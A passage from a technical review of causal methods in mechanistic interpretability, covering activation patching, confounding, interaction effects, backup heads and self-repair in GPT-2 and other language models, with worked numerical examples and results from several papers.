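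*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this problem makes an effect impossible to calculate from experiments. Its example is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. In the model, every variable except the headaches affects survival directly.

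To study harmful interactions between AZT and antibiotics, a researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is the recanting witness here. Pneumonia's direct effect on survival should reflect the pneumonia patients have with AZT, but their antibiotic use should reflect the pneumonia they would have without it. Researchers running a trial can observe each patient either with AZT or without it, so they cannot learn how often the same patient would have pneumonia in both cases.

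The corresponding question about painkillers has an answer, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. No variable has to take one value on a route that the researcher keeps and another on a route that the researcher blocks. Avin and colleagues turn this into a general rule for models without hidden common causes. An effect along selected paths is impossible to identify from experiments exactly when some variable W meets three conditions:

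1. The cause reaches W along an unblocked path.
2. W reaches the outcome along an unblocked path.
3. W also reaches the outcome along a blocked path.

The difficulty does not depend on Pearl's definition of mediation. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory in which future randomised trials can test mediation claims, without combining what would happen to one person under two different treatments. It proves that its approach and Pearl's are closely linked except when there is a recanting witness.

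Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that every component in a transformer has a recanting witness, because the residual stream it reads also feeds the path that bypasses it.

An experimenter can supply a different value to each route and so calculate the effect exactly, but the result is still hard to interpret. In the shared-input network, a patched run has g at 0 and c at 1, or the reverse, and no real input produces either combination. The effect of c is 0 when g is in its corrupted state and 1 when g is in its clean state, so c has no single effect that holds regardless of g.

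### Confounding across prompts

A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and an outcome, so the two correlate even if the supposed cause has no effect. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024) that the topic of a conversation confounds the search for components that produce toxic language. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a component that only responds to politics might appear to cause toxicity.

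Fotouhi and colleagues asked two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, to complete prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's answers and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers grouped the prompts into three topics, recorded the activations of every MLP, and weighted the examples to balance topics across prompts. They then estimated each MLP's indirect effect from the weighted recordings, without patching.

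After the adjustment, the estimated effects were spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it had appeared. They call the experiments preliminary, and they had not yet tested whether disabling the MLPs they identified would reduce toxicity. The rate of toxic answers also differed only modestly across the three topics, from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent in Bloomz and from 4.8 to 5.9 per cent in Phi-3-mini.

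Their estimates also depend on the positivity assumption that, for any topic and any activation, every prompt has some chance of occurring. A prompt largely determines a model's activations, so two different prompts may never produce the same ones. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they compressed the prompts and the activations to 25 dimensions each to make overlaps more likely. This compression discards some of the information in both.

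A prompt's topic can confound the recordings. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts are about politics. Of these, 40 contain an insult, as do 10 of the other prompts. The model gives a toxic answer exactly when the prompt contains an insult. A neuron that detects politics but has no effect on the answer will then be active for the 50 political prompts. Toxic answers follow 80 per cent of the prompts for which it is active and 20 per cent of those for which it is inactive. The neuron therefore looks important in the recordings, but comparing prompts within one topic removes the difference.

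Patching also removes this confound. An experimenter can take the neuron's value from a political prompt, insert it into a run on a prompt about cooking, and find that the answer stays the same. The experimenter sets only the neuron's value, so this example needs no correction for topic, although Fotouhi and colleagues object that patching doesn't make one.

Topic can still confound the two roles if it changes within a patching pair. Suppose the clean prompt is a political insult and the corrupted prompt is a polite question about cooking. A component that changes the answer when patched might carry the insult or the topic. If the model repeats insults only in political discussions, the topic gates the insult, and this pair changes both the gate g and the carried signal c in y = g × c. Weighting a large set of prompts would not change what differs within this pair. The experimenter needs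 one pair that varies the level of insult within the same topic, and another that keeps the same insult but varies the topic.

### What setting a head's output achieves

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite claim to Fotouhi and colleagues. They study medical models that answer questions about images, and look for the attention heads responsible when misleading text overrides a correct diagnosis. For example, a chest X-ray may show clear signs of pneumonia, but the model changes its answer when given the text "no cough reported".

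Zhu and colleagues are concerned that influences such as visual ambiguity or overlapping words could affect both a head's activity and the final answer. They therefore pair each input containing misleading text with a clean input that has the same image and question but no conflict. They patch activations from the clean run into the conflicting run. Earlier variables in the conflicting run no longer influence a patched activation, so a common cause cannot create a correlation between that activation and the answer. They conclude that any remaining change in the answer comes solely from the conflict mechanism that the head mediates.

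Patching removes the confounding that Fotouhi and colleagues worry about in recordings, but it may not show whether a component is a gate or a carrier. In y = g × c, where the gate g and the carrier c share an input, every patch cuts the input's influence on the patched component, but noising still gives g and c the same score. Similarly, the effect of patching a head can depend on another component that responded to the same conflict.

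The inserted value also differs from the original in every way that the misleading sentence changed it. The sentence introduces a wrong diagnosis, contradicts the image and lengthens the text. Restoring the clean value may undo any of these changes.

Zhu and colleagues selected individual heads using near-complete suppression instead of clean values. They looked for heads whose suppression reduced the influence of misleading text without harming answers to ordinary questions, and found six in Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. When the misleading sentence came before the question, the model followed it on 44.6 per cent of the radiology questions. Suppressing the six heads lowered this to 14.4 per cent, while suppressing six random heads lowered it only to 40.8 per cent.

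These heads matter, but they could either carry the wrong diagnosis from the text to the answer or act as gates that let the text override the image. Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states. After they suppressed the heads, one classifier could still detect the conflict, but another became much worse at predicting whether the model would follow the text. This suggests that the heads act after the model has encoded the conflict, which is compatible with either role.

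Comparing two misleading sentences could help separate the two roles. If one suggests a fracture and the other a tumour, both conflict with the image but differ in content. Patching a head that carries the diagnosis from one run into the other should move the answer from one diagnosis to the other. A gate that responds only to the conflict should be in much the same state in both runs, so patching it should change little.

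### Detecting a conflict and resolving it

The two roles can also belong to different stages of one process. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave language models worked examples with an unknown operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8". The models had to infer that the question mark stood for addition and apply it to a new pair of numbers. Across two such tasks and four models, corrupting a single example by using a different operator lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58, even though most of the examples were still correct.

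Jiao and colleagues propose that the models first encode both rules and then select one in later layers. They identify two groups of heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to certain examples and change their output a lot when those examples are corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, lose much of their preference for the correct operator when one example is wrong.

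Jiao and colleagues found the susceptible heads by measuring each head's direct contribution to the operators' logits. They decided against activation patching because giving a conflict-encoding head its clean activation would remove the need to resolve a conflict. The answer could then recover even though the patched head plays no part in resolving conflicts, so patching would wrongly identify it as one that does. They did not test this reasoning with a patching experiment.

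Ablation provides some related evidence. In Qwen3-4B, disabling vulnerability heads reduced the leading susceptible heads' sensitivity to the corrupted example significantly more than disabling random heads did. This fits a chain in which the early vulnerability heads pass on the conflict and the late susceptible heads respond to it.

If the chain is right, an early head whose patching recovers the answer does carry the corrupted example's effect. It is a false positive only in a search for heads that resolve conflicts. Comparing runs with the corrupted and corrected example cannot isolate those heads, because correcting the example removes both the wrong rule and the need to choose between rules.

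Measuring direct contributions avoids crediting the early heads, but it would miss a head that helped to resolve the conflict by controlling which examples other heads attend to. Like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, such a head would contribute little directly to the logits.

A more selective contrast would keep the conflict and change only the wrong rule. One prompt could include an example that uses multiplication, and the other could use subtraction in the same place. The models seem to transmit the specific wrong rule, since 81 per cent of the wrong answers followed the corrupted operator when corruption made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one. If patching a component turned a multiplication error into a subtraction error, that would identify the component as a carrier of the wrong rule. A head that responds only to disagreement among the examples would have a similar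 state in both runs, so changing its state would require a prompt in which all the examples agree.

### Patches that open an unused route

Shared input can even make a component with no influence on the output appear to carry an effect. This can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Patching along it replaces the value of that combination and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Distributed alignment search learns a direction whose replacement changes the output in a chosen way.

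Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a patch can produce the expected output by activating a route that the model does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, examine the small network that they use as an illustration:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

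The network copies x to the output through h₃. The neuron h₁ also equals x, but nothing downstream uses it, so it resembles the idle neuron in the lever example. The neuron h₂ could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5:

| What the experimenter patches | State (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
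| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction h₁ + h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction h₁ − h₂ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ rises by 4 between the two runs, only because h₁ copies the input. The patch adds 2 to each neuron, which reproduces this rise and leaves h₁ − h₂ unchanged. But the patch affects the output only through h₂, which stays constant unless patched. Because it changes both neurons together, the patch turns a correlation that the network ignores into a causal effect.

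Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They test for it by splitting a direction into a part that the next layer reads and a part that has no effect on it. If patching only the first part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, they suspect an illusion.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider the correct direction. Patching its readable part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 per cent of the effect, so the correct direction fails the test. The same calculation for the misleading direction, h₁ + h₂, gives 2.6, a loss of 60 per cent, which is slightly better than the result for h₃.

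These losses arise because the readable part is shorter than the original direction. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and if the readable part is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 for both h₃ and h₁ + h₂. Rescaling removes the apparent illusion in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the illusion larger. Because the output is a single number, the last layer reads only one direction, and both candidates have the same readable part. The test therefore can't distinguish them here, with or without rescaling.

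Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", pointing out that the network can be described as computing x − x + x, with more than one copy of the input. The table fits this description, since patching h₁ + h₂ raises the output by 4, patching h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. These changes add up to the total effect of 4. In this description the first two directions have effects that cancel, whereas h₁ and h₂ contribute nothing when the network is described neuron by neuron.

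Holding h₂ at its usual value of 0 and checking whether each patch still has an effect can help identify the carrier. Patching h₁ + h₂ then leaves the output at 1, while patching h₃ still raises it to 5. Holding h₂ at 0 changes nothing in an ordinary run, so the effect of x does not normally pass through h₂. An unusual state is not enough to disqualify a patch, since patching h₃ also gives a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5).

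The two groups also disagree about whether such directions matter in real models. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2's MLP layers for a direction representing the position of a name in the task with Mary and John. Wu and colleagues note that patching these directions gave the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. They regard this as a failure to find relevant structure, and report success rates of around 85 per cent in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference patching removed. That difference can fall substantially before the model changes its answer, so the low success rate is evidence against these directions being the main carrier, but not against a partial effect.

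Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching directions needs additional evidence, not that it is useless. One check that takes little compute is to patch the whole component as well. In the small network, patching h₁ and h₂ in full leaves the output at 1, so patching h₁ + h₂ alone has a large effect only because it leaves out an opposite change.

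## Backup components and interaction effects in patching scores, 2022–2026

A patch sets one component directly, but every later component that reads from it can change too. If a later component makes up for the loss, the patched one looks unimportant even when it normally produces most of the effect on the output.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in GPT-2 small after finding the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. They ablated all three at once to check for others of the same kind, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found that other heads were now writing the name to the logits. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

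In the intact model, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". The label "backup" therefore describes what the heads did after the ablation, and it covers more than one mechanism.

The usual test of a circuit, called faithfulness, ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether what remains still reproduces the model's behaviour. This test would not have revealed the backup heads or the heads that write against the right name. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without these heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for their complete circuit. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. When they removed whole groups of heads, the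 full model kept far more of its performance than the simpler circuit did.

They guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Self-repair in larger models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a Chinchilla-family model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout. Self-repair can therefore arise without dropout, though dropout may still be a cause of the backups in GPT-2.

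They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer. They found the total effect by ablating the layer. As in the earlier study of Chinchilla, only the total effect includes the resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although disrupting later layers would be expected to make it at least as large.

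To see why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effects of later layers before and after each ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while most of the others hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP layers lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. By layer 23, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs, so most of the repair there came from weaker erasure rather than from another component taking over.

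McGrath and colleagues use a small network to show how an ablation can have no effect for two different reasons. It computes y = x + f, where x copies the input u:

| Type | Value of f | Output, intact | Output with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if x is intact, u if it is not | u | u |

In the self-repair network, x carries the input's entire effect when there is no intervention, but in the erasure network the input never affects the output, so x has no effect to carry. Because x's direct effect is the same size in both networks, a direct effect alone cannot establish that a component is a carrier.

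Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in the logit} - \text{change in the head's direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation.

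Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Rushing and Nanda found it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, which have no later attention or MLP layers to compensate. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the scale falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

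$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30 per cent of self-repair. Freezing the scale during the ablation removes this part of self-repair, just as freezing it hid the effect of entropy neurons.

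### Why noising and denoising disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement between noising and denoising with two logical circuits. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are 1, so noising either component changes the output to 0, while denoising only one leaves it at 0. The earlier network y = g × c with a shared input behaves the same way. An OR circuit outputs 1 if at least one component is 1, so denoising either one restores the output, while noising only one has no effect because the other is still clean. An experimenter who uses only noising will therefore miss both components of an OR circuit, and one who uses only denoising will miss both components of an AND circuit.

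Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR circuits. This describes the primary component well, but a backup that is silent until the primary fails gives different results. Let

$$p = x, \qquad q = x(1 - p), \qquad y = p + q$$

where p is the primary component, q is the backup and x goes from 0 in the corrupted run to 1 in the clean run. In an ordinary clean run p is 1, so q is 0. If the experimenter sets p to 0, q becomes 1 and the output is unchanged. The interaction term, INT, is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

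| Component | Noising | Denoising | INT | Noising after the partner has been noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B in the AND circuit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B in the OR circuit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Primary p | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Silent backup q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The primary carries everything that reaches the output in the intact network, but its noising score is zero. It is also a gate, because its state determines whether x can pass through q. Its interaction term is negative, so gates do not always have positive interaction terms.

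The backup scores zero on all three single-component measures, just like a component that does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that single-component measurements in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The paper's method removes a chosen set of primary components and ranks the others by how much their ablation effects grow. It recovered the known backup heads on the task with Mary and John, and the paper also reports tests on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. However, the experimenter must already know the primary components, which may have scored low under noising.

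Heimersheim and Nanda write that backups usually restore only part of a head's contribution. If they restore 70 per cent, the remaining 30 per cent may still stand out. Detailed measurements of interaction terms show that the name movers in GPT-2 small are a harder case.

### Interaction as curvature

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ask what determines the size of INT. The component and its bypass both add to the residual stream, and the later layers turn the stream into the output. Write δ_M for the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean runs, and δ_B for the change in its bypass. Then

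$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where H̄ is the average curvature of the function that the later layers compute. Curvature measures how much the effect of moving the stream in one direction changes when the stream also moves in another. If the later layers responded along a straight line, the effect of the component would be the same whatever the bypass contained, and INT would be zero.

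A function of one variable shows how the formula works. Suppose the output is 10z + z², where z is the component plus the bypass and both start at 0. The curvature is 2 everywhere. If the component rises by 2 and the bypass by 3, denoising the component gives 24 and noising it gives 75 − 39 = 36. The difference, INT, is 12, which is the curvature times the two changes (2 × 2 × 3). If the two inputs are more alike, and the component rises by only 1 and the bypass by 1.5, denoising gives 11 and INT is 3. Halving the changes roughly halves the denoising effect but reduces the interaction to a quarter.

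Similar prompts can therefore make interactions seem negligible. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues use this to explain why noising and denoising roughly agreed in the gender bias study. They also gradually moved the patched value of each of six heads in GPT-2 small from clean to corrupted. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Curvature can come from a gate multiplying a carrier, the softmax in later attention heads, the nonlinear functions in MLPs, or normalisation. The formula doesn't distinguish these sources, so a large INT shows that a component's effect depends on its surroundings, but not why.

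Tracr turns a hand-written program into a transformer, so researchers already know how the network works. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured the interaction terms in 129 such transformers. In 99 of them, INT was practically zero for every component and input pair, because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the stream and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on benchmarks built from these networks and still fail on a language model.

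### How far the rankings differ

Researchers often patch every head and keep those with the highest scores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads once by noising and once by denoising to see whether the direction of patching affects this selection. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task and contrast | Model | Rank correlation |
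|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, the two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year, start year changed | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, replaced with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, replaced with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
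| Choosing a later year, start year changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the task with years, the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 1732 with 1701, so almost any ending is correct.

Both versions of the Mary and John task use the same model and the same clean sentences, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the contrast alone.

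In GPT-2 small, the rankings differ even for the heads that matter most. These correlations alone don't show this, because they count every head equally. Most heads have little effect on any one task, and their order may be partly noise, so a low correlation could reflect differences among those heads only.

### The name circuit, head by head

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each pair consists of a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, and the same sentence with three unrelated names. The numbers below are average changes in the logit difference, and the ranks run from the most helpful head to the most harmful.

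| Head | Role | Denoising | INT | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
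| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) can restore 2.575 of the logit difference by itself, more than any other head. Noising it lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up most of the loss. Noising head 9.6 raises the logit difference, even though that head copies the right name. Head 9.6 ranks 142nd of 144 by noising score, so keeping only the 26 highest-scoring heads would discard this carrier.

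Ranking by denoising causes the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, which detect that a name is repeated. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising. The corrupted sentence contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives the others in the chain little of the information they need.

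Another reason S-inhibition heads fail to restore the answer is that they direct the name movers' attention, but the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to attend to.

The average effects are estimated precisely, but effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect, so a head's average score may be a poor guide to what it does on a particular sentence.

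### What a positive interaction can mean

Searching for gates by looking for positive interaction terms (INT) would not work, as the other heads show, even though the S-inhibition heads are gates for the names and have positive INT. INT is measured against all of a head's surroundings together, so it cannot identify which other head is responsible for the interaction.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues therefore also measure interactions between pairs of heads. They noise both heads in the clean run and subtract the two separate noising effects:

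$$\text{cross-interaction} = \text{noising both} - \text{noising the first} - \text{noising the second}$$

The result is the change in one head's noising effect after the other has been noised. A negative value means the head loses importance when the other is noised, and a positive value means it gains importance or does less harm.

| Head | Partner | Head's INT | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
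| Induction head 5.5 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | 1.062 | −0.503 |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | 0.365 | 0.630 |
| Backup 10.2 | All three name movers | −0.074 | 0.260 |
| Backup 10.10 | All three name movers | −0.368 | −0.015 |

The first row shows serial dependence. Head 5.5 carries the position of the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. Noising it normally lowers the score by 1.082, but by only about 0.58 once head 8.6 has been noised, because part of its signal no longer reaches the name movers. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine repetition heads have negative cross-interactions. Head 5.5 has a positive INT because its signal is useful only when later heads can act on it.

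The second row shows conditional harm. In both runs, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the name it attends to, but it does less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted run, so its INT is positive. The amount of harm depends on S-inhibition, and noising 8.6 halves it from 1.25 to 0.62. Head 10.7 writes directly against the right answer, so treating its positive INT as a sign of gating would misrepresent its role.

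A negative cross-interaction does not identify a gate either, because a chain can produce one too. If one component copies another, noising either one lowers the output by 1, and so does noising both, so the cross-interaction is −1. The network y = g × c gives the same three results when both factors follow the input. To tell a chain from a gate, an experimenter must still check whether the second component receives the signal from the first or only a change in where it attends.

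### Two kinds of backup

Four of Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads resemble name movers and have negative interaction terms. For three of the four, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, the cross-interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in size, so these heads contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are working. Their negative interaction terms must come from interactions with other parts of the network, and so are not evidence that these heads contribute more when the name movers fail.

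Some less similar heads do respond when the name movers are noised. The noising effect of head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the answer, with an effect of −0.36, to helping it, with an effect of 0.24.

The largest reported change is in head 10.7, whose effect goes from −1.25 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues did not classify this head as a backup. Much of the apparent replacement may come from heads that stop opposing the answer, as in the late layers of the Chinchilla model.

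Some MLPs also overlap in function. In the task with years, replacing the output of the second early MLP (MLP1) with an average lowers the score by 0.374, and doing the same to the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Hanna and colleagues, who first described this circuit, had presented most of the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it. A pure chain would have given a negative cross-interaction.

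### Removing the circuit and removing everything

Interactions between large groups of heads can make noising more heads lower the logit difference by less. On the 1,000 pairs, noising the 26 heads of the name circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while noising all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Noising all 144 has the smaller effect on 860 of the pairs, so a few extreme pairs don't explain the gap between the averages.

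The other 118 heads account for this. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between these heads and the circuit is −2.52.

The circuit's faithfulness score comes from removing the 118 heads outside the circuit and keeping the 26 inside it. That experiment measures the 1.44, but its result can't be used to predict what the 118 heads will do when the circuit is removed. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to test the model with the circuit removed and the other heads kept.

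### Holding the backups in place

If a backup hides a carrier by responding to the patch, the experimenter can stop the backup from responding. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues develop this approach in *Slaying the Hydra*, using an idea from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If we remove only her throw, Billy's rock breaks the bottle instead. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break.

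A component that the experimenter holds fixed in this way is called a witness. For noising, the experimenter gives component M its corrupted value and pins a set of later components, W, to their clean values:

$$\text{noising effect with witnesses} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

In the network with a silent backup, pinning q to its clean value of 0 raises the primary's noising effect from 0 to 1. The name movers' score in GPT-2 small also rises, from 0.14 under plain noising to 1.16 when averaged over different choices of witnesses, while the backup name movers' score falls from 0.74 to 0.60.

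Pinning can also hide a component's effect. An S-inhibition head affects the answer mainly by changing what the name movers write, so noising it changes little if the experimenter pins the name movers to their clean outputs. Pinning every later head therefore understates the effects of gates and the early links of a chain, relative to carriers that write directly to the output. No single set of witnesses works for both primary carriers and gates, because the experimenter has to pin a carrier's backup to measure the carrier but leave free the heads a gate controls to measure the gate.

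### Learning which sets to patch

Experimenters rarely know which components to pin. An exhaustive search is out of the question, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues propose an algorithm called JuntaLearner that learns which sets are worth patching. It gives each head an adjustable number, starting at zero, and proceeds as follows:

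1. Add random noise to every head's number and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to draw several sets.
2. For each set, choose some of the later heads at random as witnesses and pin them to their clean values. The experimenter decides in advance whether to pin none, half or all of them.
3. Noise the whole set on a batch of prompt pairs and record how far the logit difference falls.
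4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads whose inclusion makes the loss larger.
5. After a while, reduce k and continue. The default sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
6. Rank the heads by the gradients that they received throughout training, after limiting the influence of any single step.

Starting with large sets exposes heads that can replace each other. In the OR circuit, noising A or B alone has no effect, so a search restricted to single components cannot distinguish either one from an irrelevant component. A set that contains both A and B has a score of 1. The smaller sets that follow help separate useful components from those that were only sampled alongside them.

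Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Besides faithfulness, they report "kill" and "net". "Kill" is the loss from noising the selected heads, as a share of the loss from noising every head. "Net" subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. They average each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving small circuits extra weight. They compared JuntaLearner with methods including Matryoshka Attribution, which learns its ranking by patching everything outside the circuit.

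| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner hardly improves on noising heads one at a time, the method whose failures motivated it. The larger lead in the first row comes from picking the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task, so selection may explain some of it. The gain in speed is clearer on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training on the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising every head.

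Witnesses contributed less than the example of the name movers might suggest. The default setting for each of the three models pins none of them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues estimate that pinning every eligible head lowers all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improves net but reduces kill and faithfulness. They cannot explain the difference between models, though it could be partly because full pinning loses gates and early links. Training on shrinking sets improved all three measures on every model.

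The main experiments rank only attention heads, so they would miss backups in MLPs. A high rank also does not show whether a head is a gate or a carrier, because JuntaLearner rewards both equally if noising either one removes the answer.

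## Gates and carriers in the detection of injected concepts, 2026

Ranking heads by importance doesn't show which ones gate and which ones carry. Two papers from 2026 explicitly assign these roles to components involved in a language model's reports that someone has altered its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, from March, divides the work between "evidence carrier" and "gate" features. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from September, divides a similar task between "gate" and "router" heads.

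### The concept-injection task

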